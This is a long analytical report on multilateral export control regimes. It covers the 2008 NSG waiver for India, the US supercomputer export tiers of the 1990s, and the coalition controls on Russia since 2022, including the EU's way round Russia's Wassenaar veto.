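In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to work towards full civil nuclear cooperation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 condition prevented this, so the United States, which had promoted the rule, had to ask the group to waive it. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner because it saw the country as a democracy and a growing economic and military power that could balance China. These reasons had little to do with whether India met the group's nuclear requirements.

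India did make commitments in return. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists seven steps that India had taken or promised:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in phases, and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA
- conclude a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008
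- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, for its civilian facilities
- withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it
- run an effective national system of export controls
- bring its control lists into line with the group's and follow the group's guidelines
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for bombs

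In exchange, members could sell India nuclear items and related dual-use goods for civilian facilities under inspection. All the group's other conditions of supply still applied, and members had to report certain approved sales to one another.

India thus met the usual requirements on export controls but not the one on full-scope inspection, because its military plants remained closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* called the Additional Protocol largely symbolic for this reason. The moratorium on testing was also existing policy, which India could abandon without breaking a treaty.

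Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested again, and they wanted an explicit ban on transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs as well as fuel. India demanded a "clean" exemption without such terms.

The decisive meeting took place in Vienna on 4–6 September 2008 and ran a day longer than planned. On the second day, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated the commitment to the moratorium in a statement. According to Varadarajan (2008), the six states welcomed it but still wanted to make the exemption conditional on India's promises. Sengupta and Mazzetti (2008) reported in *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* that the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, meanwhile made at least two dozen calls to foreign officials.

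Accounts differ on who held out longest. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, while Sengupta and Mazzetti name Austria, China and New Zealand. Pacific Forum (2019) describes Austria and Ireland as the last open opponents and says China reportedly encouraged them. Rice called the Chinese foreign minister early on the final day, and Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao. The Chinese delegation then stayed away from the last session, and the remaining members adopted the exemption by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that many of those present felt the Americans had pushed them into the decision.

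The final text does not automatically end nuclear trade if India conducts another nuclear test. It describes the new policy as "based on" India's commitments, and New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption void. Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Any member can call for consultations, but the group would need consensus to end the trade, so a single member that supports India could keep the exemption in force. The same rule had allowed any member to block the exemption and keep the 1992 condition in force for India. US law is stricter and requires American nuclear trade with India to stop after a test unless the president intervenes.

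The opponents did better on enrichment and reprocessing. American diplomats had persuaded them to drop an explicit ban on such transfers, partly because the group was already negotiating tighter rules for everyone. One draft of those rules would have limited the transfers to parties to the NPT. The group agreed on new rules in 2011, and Indian media and opposition parties immediately accused it of reversing the exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

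Singh said the 2008 decision ended India's isolation from the "nuclear mainstream". Supporters argued that it was better to bring India into the system than to treat it as an outcast. Their argument has some merit, since the 1992 condition had not persuaded India to give up its weapons or join the treaty, whereas the exemption brought commitments on inspections and exports.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said the exemption violated the NPT. This is debatable, because the treaty requires inspection of the nuclear material and equipment that its members supply, and the exemption kept that requirement. The exemption conflicts more clearly with the treaty members' 1995 decision to endorse full-scope safeguards as a condition of new nuclear supply.

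The exemption has achieved less commercially than its supporters hoped. India gained access to foreign uranium when it was running short, and has signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states. The State Department projected in 2008 that India would import at least eight reactors by 2012. Hibbs wrote that none of the 12 nuclear power plants India had planned with American and French industry had materialised by late 2024. Officials in the supplier countries mainly blamed India's rules on liability for nuclear accidents. India passed a law in 2025 that should make it easier for foreign firms to enter the market.

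Pakistan received no comparable exemption. It had confirmed in 2004 that Khan's network passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the suppliers had a reason based on conduct to treat it differently from India. But the group never turned India's seven steps into criteria that other states could try to meet. Pakistan, with Chinese support, has since demanded criteria that apply equally to every state outside the NPT. China has also continued to supply Pakistan with power reactors, citing contracts from before 1992.

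### Three admissions and one blocked application

With American support, India joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. None of the three requires compliance with the NPT, so India could enter them without a special exception. India hoped membership would strengthen its case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

India can now block new controls in the MTCR, whose guidelines the United States enforced against it in 1992. Some members are uneasy about this. One official from a Nuclear Suppliers Group government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside the other regimes, but gave no details because their proceedings are confidential. Soon after joining the MTCR, India agreed to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile with Russia, and Western governments that had supported its admission criticised the project.

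The trade in rocket engines may also revive. The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025) describes talks between Russia's space agency and India. Earlier discussions concerned the RD-170 and RD-171, large Soviet-era engines. The MTCR's guidelines still call for restraint, but the sanctions law that Boucher described in 1992 covered trade between non-members, and Russia and India are now both members.

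India formally applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and Pakistan applied at about the same time with China's encouragement. Under guidance from 2001, members should consider whether an applicant can supply controlled items, follows the guidelines, has working export controls, supports non-proliferation efforts, and complies with the NPT or an equivalent agreement. These are factors to weigh, so the guidance does not strictly exclude a state outside the treaty. France had not joined the treaty when it helped found the group. Members have never agreed on what a state might offer in place of treaty membership.

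At a plenary in Seoul in June 2016, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made no decision on India and agreed to keep discussing states outside the NPT. *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reported that 47 of the 48 members supported India and that China led the opposition. China argued that admitting India alone would discriminate against others. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the group, then worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to every applicant. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the proposal favoured India over Pakistan.

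The 47-to-1 count probably exaggerates India's support. According to Hibbs, several important suppliers that back India's membership in principle do not want it to join yet, and China's opposition may spare them from saying so. They also have to consider how India would use its vote, since whichever applicant joins first could block the other. Members could require the first to promise not to do this, but that would weaken the consensus rule.

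India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2026. The group had 48 member governments in April, and no state had joined since 2013. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported that in June Slovakia reaffirmed what a joint statement with India called its "constructive approach" to the application. EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* questioned whether India's new nuclear law would be enough to win it admission.

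Membership would probably do little for India's nuclear industry, which can already import what it needs for inspected civilian plants. India would gain recognition as a responsible nuclear power and a say in the rules. Hibbs attributes India's campaign to join partly to great-power ambition and domestic politics.

### The charge of discrimination

India spent decades arguing that the regimes were unjust before it asked to join them. Chaurasiya (2024) argues in *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime* that the regimes discriminated against India and targeted it. Nuclear officials in India and Pakistan complained more broadly that the NPT was a means for rich states with advanced technology to hold back poor ones. India's attitude changed in the 2000s, when it sought closer ties with the United States and began to identify with the established nuclear powers.

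The engine dispute provides the best evidence that commercial interests played a part. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, defended the cancellation at a parliamentary hearing in Moscow. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that he said the cancellation would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the satellite launch market. He expected about $600 million from cooperation with the Americans, compared with $350 million from India. His remarks show that a supplier stood to profit from a non-proliferation rule. But he was justifying an unpopular decision to legislators, and his remarks don't establish why the United States opposed the sale.

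The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that India helped to found, has long objected to restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes. China has taken up the issue at the United Nations, sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses since 2021. In 2023 it alleged in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, that the regimes unduly restrict exports to developing states, and it called for a different approach to multilateral trade controls. Brockmann and Héau describe this as "thinly veiled criticism" of the regimes. Several developing states followed China's lead.

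China's position is awkward because it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has used the group's consensus rule to keep out India, a large developing state. Some members of the regimes partly share the developing states' concern. When Brazil became chair of the MTCR in 2023, it promised to seek a balance between controlling missile technology and the right to obtain it for legitimate purposes.

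The suppliers reply that controls make peaceful trade possible, because a government is more willing to sell a reactor if it trusts the buyer not to misuse it. Tropepi made this case for the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the 2026 NPT review conference, saying the group provides "a framework of predictability and confidence" (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). The group also publishes its guidelines for any state to adopt and holds seminars for non-members, including one for African states in 2025.

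The reply is strongest for the period before 2008. India had used imported civilian technology to make an explosive, and the 1992 condition applied equally to Pakistan. The Russian rocket stage far exceeded a published limit. The exemption is harder to defend as a rule applied neutrally, because India still did not meet the condition and the group offered no other state the same terms. India's promises and export record helped its supporters argue for the exemption, but the United States had taken up the cause because it wanted India as a strategic partner.

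## Supercomputers in the 1990s: sorting countries into tiers

In January 1996 the United States placed every country in one of four tiers, which determined how powerful a computer American firms could sell there without a licence. The scheme was unilateral, though it grew out of an agreement with Japan. It is the closest forerunner of the tiers the US government drew up for AI chips in January 2025.

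### The agreement with Japan

American firms had few serious rivals in supercomputers until Japanese manufacturers began to compete in the early 1980s. *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control exports of the fastest machines jointly. The agreement also covered sales to non-communist countries, which CoCom did not restrict, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

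For seven years the American and Japanese governments controlled exports of about ten named machines under terms they did not publish. American manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan was easier on its own firms. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Each government also had 30 days to review the other's licence applications.

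CoCom had adopted the MTOPS measure in 1990. It starts from the number of operations a computer's processors could in theory perform each second, and adjusts for word length, the number of bits a processor handles at once. MTOPS depends only on hardware, so officials could compare very different machines without testing any software. Total processing performance, the current US measure for AI chips, also combines operations with bit length.

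The security conditions on a sale depended on the buyer's country. The United States and Japan imposed none on each other and very few on close allies such as Britain and France. South Korea and Sweden had to provide a safeguards plan, some other countries also needed a certificate from their own government, and Iran could generally expect a refusal. Safeguards could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and limits on who could use it.

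In 1986 the Indian Weather Bureau installed an American Cray X-MP under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Goodman and colleagues report that these restrictions and the high price of foreign machines led Indian institutes to build their own supercomputers from commercially available processors. Their best-known series, Param, sold in India and five other countries, but US energy officials rated it at only about 2,000 MTOPS in 1998.

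### The four tiers

In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the shared limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. President Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995. It took effect in January 1996 through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. The table shows the original limits, with country counts from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

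| Tier | Countries | Typical members | When a sale needed a licence | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Not required | None needed |
| 2 | 106 | Latin America, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for everyone | Case by case for military and weapons-related buyers; generally approve for others |
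| 4 | 7 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | All computers, or from 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria | Generally refuse |

An American firm could therefore sell a 5,000 MTOPS workstation to a civilian engineering company in India without a licence, but needed one to sell the same machine to an Indian missile laboratory. The firm had to work out for itself which kind of buyer it had. The United States generally refused sales only to Tier 4 countries, which it regarded as supporters of terrorism.

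Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria: whether a country had weapons programmes of concern, whether it followed the export control regimes, how well it controlled its own exports, whether it was under UN sanctions, its licensing history, and its overall relations with the United States. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, some countries were in Tier 3 because of their region rather than their own conduct. Israel, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in the same tier as China.

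The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from Tier 2 to Tier 1 in August 1999, five months after the last three joined NATO.

The new limits eliminated most licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while refusals rose from one to six. From January 1996 to September 1997, American firms exported 3,967 machines of at least 2,000 MTOPS, 72% of them to Tier 1. China received 77 without individual licences.

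Some computers reached buyers the rules were meant to exclude. GAO counted 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson also describe a Sun Microsystems computer that American officials reportedly found at a Chinese military research institute. One of Sun's distributors in Hong Kong, a Tier 2 territory, had allegedly sold it without a licence.

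Congress responded with a law requiring firms to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to check afterwards that each machine was where it should be. It had checked 104 of the 390 machines exported in fiscal year 1998, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Even when inspectors confirmed a computer's location, they could not easily tell what its owner used it for.

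### How ordinary computers overtook the limits

The 195 MTOPS limit that the United States and Japan set in June 1991 was meant to mark where supercomputers began. When Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations now exceeded them. By 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip reached 408 MTOPS, more than twice the 1991 limit.

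The 1996 limits became outdated just as quickly. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the original limit for military buyers in Tier 3. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for any buyer in China under the 1996 rules.

The US government therefore kept raising the limits. For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000 and 28,000 that August. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000 and merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. A year later the Bush administration announced a limit of 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 limit.

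Goodman and colleagues had explained in 1995 why any fixed limit would go out of date. They proposed that officials choose a limit between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically keep from a determined buyer. The ceiling was the performance needed for the least demanding military task that required a computer above the floor. In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and found a group of military research tasks that began at about 7,000.

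The floor rises as computers improve and spread, but the computing power needed for a given task stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. Sooner or later, an uncontrollable computer can do the task, and export controls can no longer stop a country from doing it. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. A performance limit stays useful only if new military tasks keep appearing that need much more power than ordinary machines provide. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to pass 16,000 MTOPS before 2000, and recommended a review at least once a year.

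### Limits based on the market

GAO objected that officials were setting the limits according to what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000, the administration raised the Tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The increase to 190,000 reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, since a popular 32-processor server built with it would have about that performance.

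The law required the president to report to Congress every potential military use of computers up to a proposed limit and to assess how those uses would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the president's August 2000 justification with a 1998 Stanford study, which listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The justification mentioned only 22 applications and did not explain how any of them would affect American security if a particular country had them.

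The original tiers had the same weakness. GAO found in 1998 that the government had raised the limits without anyone assessing what countries such as China could do with the computers. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when Goodman and colleagues considered any computer below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

GAO also criticised Goodman and colleagues for giving too little evidence of what could not be controlled, and for failing to assess foreign military uses, which the government had asked them to do. Goodman replied that the government didn't collect the necessary data. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, again described a lack of information. The authors had asked US security agencies which countries could make good use of such computers,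 and for what, but received few answers. They concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

A US Energy Department assessment completed in June 1998 shows what the missing analysis might have looked like. It found that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just gained test data that would let them make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A country designing its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers. How much a computer helped a weapons programme therefore depended heavily on what else the programme had, which a limit in MTOPS could not reflect.

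### Many small machines in place of a large one

Buyers could also get around the limits by clustering, or linking many ordinary computers so that each works on part of a calculation at the same time. By May 1999, engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for a single machine sold to China or Russia was still 28,000 MTOPS after the August 2000 increase. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they covered individual machines.

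The figure of 70,000 probably overstates what a buyer gained. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of problems and manage data movement by hand. MTOPS also takes little account of how quickly processors can exchange data or fetch it from memory. Even for commercially built computers, experts found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

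Still, the countries targeted by the controls could build clusters. China and India had the necessary skills, and one Indian centre on the US Entity List advertised its own cluster design. Controls on the network equipment that joins computers might have helped, but critics said other countries sold such equipment cheaply. GAO reported that industry thought only some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled.

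### The case for looser limits

The Commerce Department defended the 1996 policy as a replacement for "a relic of the Cold War". It argued that powerful computers were changing quickly, spreading widely and becoming hard to control. It also said that many military tasks did not need them, and that a computer alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. GAO asked for the research behind this last claim and received only the 1995 Stanford study. The Defense Department, meanwhile, listed high-performance computing among the technologies that modern warfare depended on.

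Commerce and GAO disagreed most sharply about when to consider a computer available. GAO looked for foreign manufacturers and found little competition outside Japan and Germany, whose governments had similar controls. It concluded in 1998 that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Commerce considered this test outdated in a global market. Goodman and colleagues had argued that American computers became impossible to control after about two years on the open market, because owners replaced them and manufacturers lost track of the old ones.

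GAO had better evidence about manufacturers in 1998 than Commerce did. But its finding on clusters two years later supports Commerce's view that blocking sales of individual machines could not stop computing power from spreading. GAO was still right that the government should have examined which military uses it was giving up.

Industry added that foreign sales paid for the research that kept American firms ahead. Sales to China contributed little of that money at the time. In 2004 China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of US exports of those goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to only $35 million that year, although this figure leaves out sales that firms never tried to make.

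### A new measure in 2006

In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

The member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the old formula in December 2005 with Adjusted Peak Performance, which measures how fast a computer can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more. The unit is the weighted teraflop, based on trillions of such operations per second. The United States adopted the new formula in April 2006 through a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The rule also moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that changing to teraflops would only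 replace one measure of speed with another and would not solve the problem of fast-changing technology.

The United States kept separate tiers and continued to require licences for the most powerful computers sold to Tier 3, but it had already relaxed its controls on the chips inside them. Since January 2003, exporters of general-purpose microprocessors above 6,500 MTOPS had needed a licence only for countries the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism and for military users in countries such as China and Russia. A civilian firm in China could buy these processors freely, even if a complete computer built from them would have needed a licence.

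## Russia: a regime member that became a target

Under the computer tiers of the 1990s, a civilian firm in Russia could buy fairly powerful American computers without a licence. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Russian military after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, they stopped licensing most exports of advanced electronics to any Russian buyer.

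Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and still belongs to it, so it can veto any change to the regime's control lists. The governments that refused Russia technology therefore acted outside the regimes, through controls they agreed among themselves.

### The controls of February 2022

On the day of the invasion, BIS announced that it would require a licence to export to Russia any item in seven of the ten categories on the US control list. The seven categories cover electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors and lasers, navigation equipment, marine technology and aerospace. Exporters had previously been able to sell many of these items to civilian buyers in Russia without a licence. BIS said it would refuse nearly all applications, with a few exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian aid. For Russian military buyers, the licence requirement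 covered almost everything under US export law except food and medicine. Within a week, the US applied the same controls to Belarus, which had let Russian forces attack from its territory.

Wassenaar's consensus rule did not prevent the coalition from restricting exports to Russia, because the rule applies to the common lists and not to individual licences. Russia could block a new entry on the list of controlled computers, but it could not make Germany or Japan sell it a computer. The shared lists made the coalition's work easier, because its members already described most of the goods in the same terms.

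Russia lost access because of its conduct, but the controls included no list of steps for regaining it comparable to the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group recorded for India in 2008. Individual organisations have a clearer way to get restrictions eased. In November 2026 the EU removed one from its list of entities under stricter export restrictions. The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) reports that the organisation had stopped the behaviour that led to its listing and given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia.

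### The exemption for allies

Controls only on exports from the United States would have left Russia free to buy chips from Asia or machine tools from Europe. BIS therefore wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for Russia as a whole and one for its military buyers. A company that made chips in Japan with specified American technology or equipment would need an American licence to sell them to Russia.

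BIS exempted countries that adopted "substantially similar" controls of their own. A Japanese manufacturer, for example, would then apply only to the Japanese government for a license and could ignore the new American rules. The exemption let governments keep control over their own firms' exports. BIS first exempted 32 countries: the 27 EU members, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand.

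South Korea was missing from the first list. On 28 February it announced that it would block exports of strategic goods to Russia, and within a week the United States agreed to exempt it. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland followed in April, and Taiwan later. These additions brought the group to 39 governments, including the United States. BIS calls it the Global Export Control Coalition. Unlike CoCom, the coalition has no weekly meetings and no veto over members' sales.

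The exemption probably influenced South Korea more than Europe. The EU adopted its own export bans the day after the invasion, and its members had strong reasons to weaken an army fighting on their border. The speed of South Korea's change suggests that the prospect of American licensing mattered, although the government was also under diplomatic pressure to join its allies.

Apart from Russia and Ukraine, five Wassenaar members stayed out of the coalition: Argentina, India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye. They had agreed to control the same kinds of goods as the coalition but had not agreed to refuse them to Russia.

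### How much still reached Russia

Researchers have measured the leakage in two ways. The first is to take captured weapons apart and identify their components. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported finding at least 450 different foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Most came from American companies. Only about 80 of the component types were subject to US export controls, which shows how much Russian weapons depended on ordinary commercial parts. But many of the parts must have entered Russia before the invasion, so the count is little help in judging whether the new controls worked.

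Later weapons are better evidence. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports a statement by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that Russia used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, or about 190 each, in an overnight attack in October 2025. Most of the components were in attack drones. The total is presumably an estimate based on the contents of each type of weapon, since nobody could have taken apart every drone. It includes components from Chinese companies, which the coalition does not control.

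The second method uses customs data on individual shipments. The Kyiv School of Economics examined Russia's imports in the categories of goods that the coalition considered most important to Russian weapons. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of them, only about 10% less than in a comparable period before the controls. Imports had fallen sharply in early 2022, then recovered as new suppliers and routes appeared.

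The 10% figure probably understates the effect of the controls, because it measures value. If middlemen charged Russian buyers more for each chip, the number of chips fell further than spending did. Russia also needed more components because it was fighting a major war. But customs records omit smuggled and falsely described goods. The controls seem to have made Russian weapons more expensive and harder to supply, but they did not stop production.

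The goods mostly travelled through countries outside the coalition. The European Parliament's research service, in a briefing summarised by WorldECR, names China, Hong Kong, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as transit points. It says investigators find American components most often, but that parts also come from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU countries. A manufacturer in Austria might lawfully sell a common chip to a distributor in Hong Kong and never learn that the distributor resold it to a Russian drone maker.

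The coalition's members have responded by adding companies to their lists one at a time. On 25 November 2026, the EU imposed trade restrictions on another 15 Russian entities for their part in the country's military industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). Listing foreign middlemen has led to retaliation. After the EU included 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong in a package of sanctions against Russia, China barred exports of dual-use items to 14 European entities in July 2026, including the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson described the measure as a response to the EU's, and Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) quotes no separate complaint against the European firms.

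### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

While the coalition was denying Russia technology, its members still had to negotiate with Russia over what the Wassenaar Arrangement would control. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, Russia has used its veto to block updates since the 2022 invasion. The proposals that failed to win agreement included controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, for which members wanted common rules before sales spread.

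Russia's veto worsened a process that was already slow. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that adding a technology to the list can take up to three years. The plenary, where members adopt changes, meets only once a year. The pandemic caused further delay, and the plenary of late 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

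Members could still agree on some changes to the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records new controls on suborbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing. The changes of December 2025 were more modest. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance. Neither statement mentions quantum computers. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, on the regime's thirtieth anniversary, but no results had appeared by 5 December.

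Russia can also keep new members out. Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017, began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a report from Radio Free Europe, quotes a Montenegrin government document that says the country has met all the conditions and that Russia has obstructed new members "for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to Radio Free Europe's questions. The European Commission has said that one member, which it did not name, also blocked Albania's accession.

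Montenegro cannot join Wassenaar without the consent of Russia, which the EU is trying to cut off from the technologies Wassenaar controls. The EU expects Montenegro to join as part of its preparation for EU membership, and the military analyst Aleksandar Radić told Radio Free Europe that the country already acts in line with Wassenaar's rules. Wassenaar has admitted no new members since India in 2017.

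### The US rule of September 2024

Governments that could not get an item onto the Wassenaar list began to control it themselves. In 2024, countries including Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway introduced or extended national controls, mostly on quantum computing and chipmaking. Japan said it aimed to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", while Norway stressed that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt the same ones.

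On 6 September 2024 BIS connected these national controls. It introduced licence requirements for exports to every country, including allies, of quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, 3D printing equipment and the technology for a new type of transistor used in the most advanced chips. It also created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls of their own. According to CSIS, the exception covered 24 technologies and 11 countries: Japan, Australia and nine European countries.

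The exception applies item by item, so a country can qualify for one technology and not for another. For example, an American firm can ship a quantum computer to a laboratory in an allied country without applying to BIS if that country has put the same class of quantum computer on its own control list. The United States takes this risk because the laboratory would then need its own government's permission to send the machine elsewhere. If the country has not adopted the control, the firm needs a licence.

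BIS had used a similar incentive in 2022, when it exempted allies' sales to Russia from the American licence requirement. The 2024 exception, which had no named target, instead made it easier for allies to buy from the United States. An eligible country had to control exports of the listed items, but did not have to promise to refuse them to any particular buyer.

This unilateral rule encouraged coordination among several countries. The United States chose the technologies and judged whether another country's controls were equivalent. Thea Kendler, the US official responsible for the policy, said it was meant to "develop and coordinate" controls with like-minded partners. The partners had some influence, since many of the items came from proposals that governments had already discussed within Wassenaar.

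### How the EU got round the veto

When Russia vetoed an item at Wassenaar, it also kept that item off the EU's common list of dual-use items, a legal problem the United States did not have. The list, known as Annex I, binds all 27 members, but the European Commission can generally update it only to reflect what member states have accepted in the regimes or in treaties. As WorldECR explains, this is because the member states, not the Commission, belong to the regimes. The main exception to this limit is surveillance technology.

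Member states could still adopt national controls, and more than half of them did. Such controls are easy to avoid because goods move freely within the EU. If France controls a quantum component and a neighbouring state does not, a buyer can take the component to the neighbour and export it from there. The Commission calls this "forum shopping". EU law offers a partial remedy, which member states do not have to use. The Commission publishes the national lists, most recently in July 2026, and any member state may then require a licence for an item on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

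Industry groups disagreed about what should come next. The German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, whether or not Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to have its own export control regime. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that small companies had difficulty with conflicting national rules.

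The Commission's solution was to use its existing power under Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation, which lets it amend Annex I in line with "commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) used this declaration as the basis for adding items that Wassenaar had not adopted.

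This reading of the law is open to challenge. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so a proposal that Russia blocked arguably created no commitment. Cyprus also belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. The Commission's better argument is that Article 17(1) refers to what member states have accepted, and a regime member can promise more than the regime requires. The law firm Covington describes the move in *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) as an attempt to overcome the impasse. The approach avoids Russia's veto but requires unanimity within the EU, so any of the 27 members could block it.

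The new entries covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings, 3D printers and peptide synthesisers, which assemble short chains of amino acids. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments stopped the update during the two-month scrutiny period. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November 2025. It took effect the next day, less than six months after the member states' declaration, though they had been discussing some of the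 items for years.

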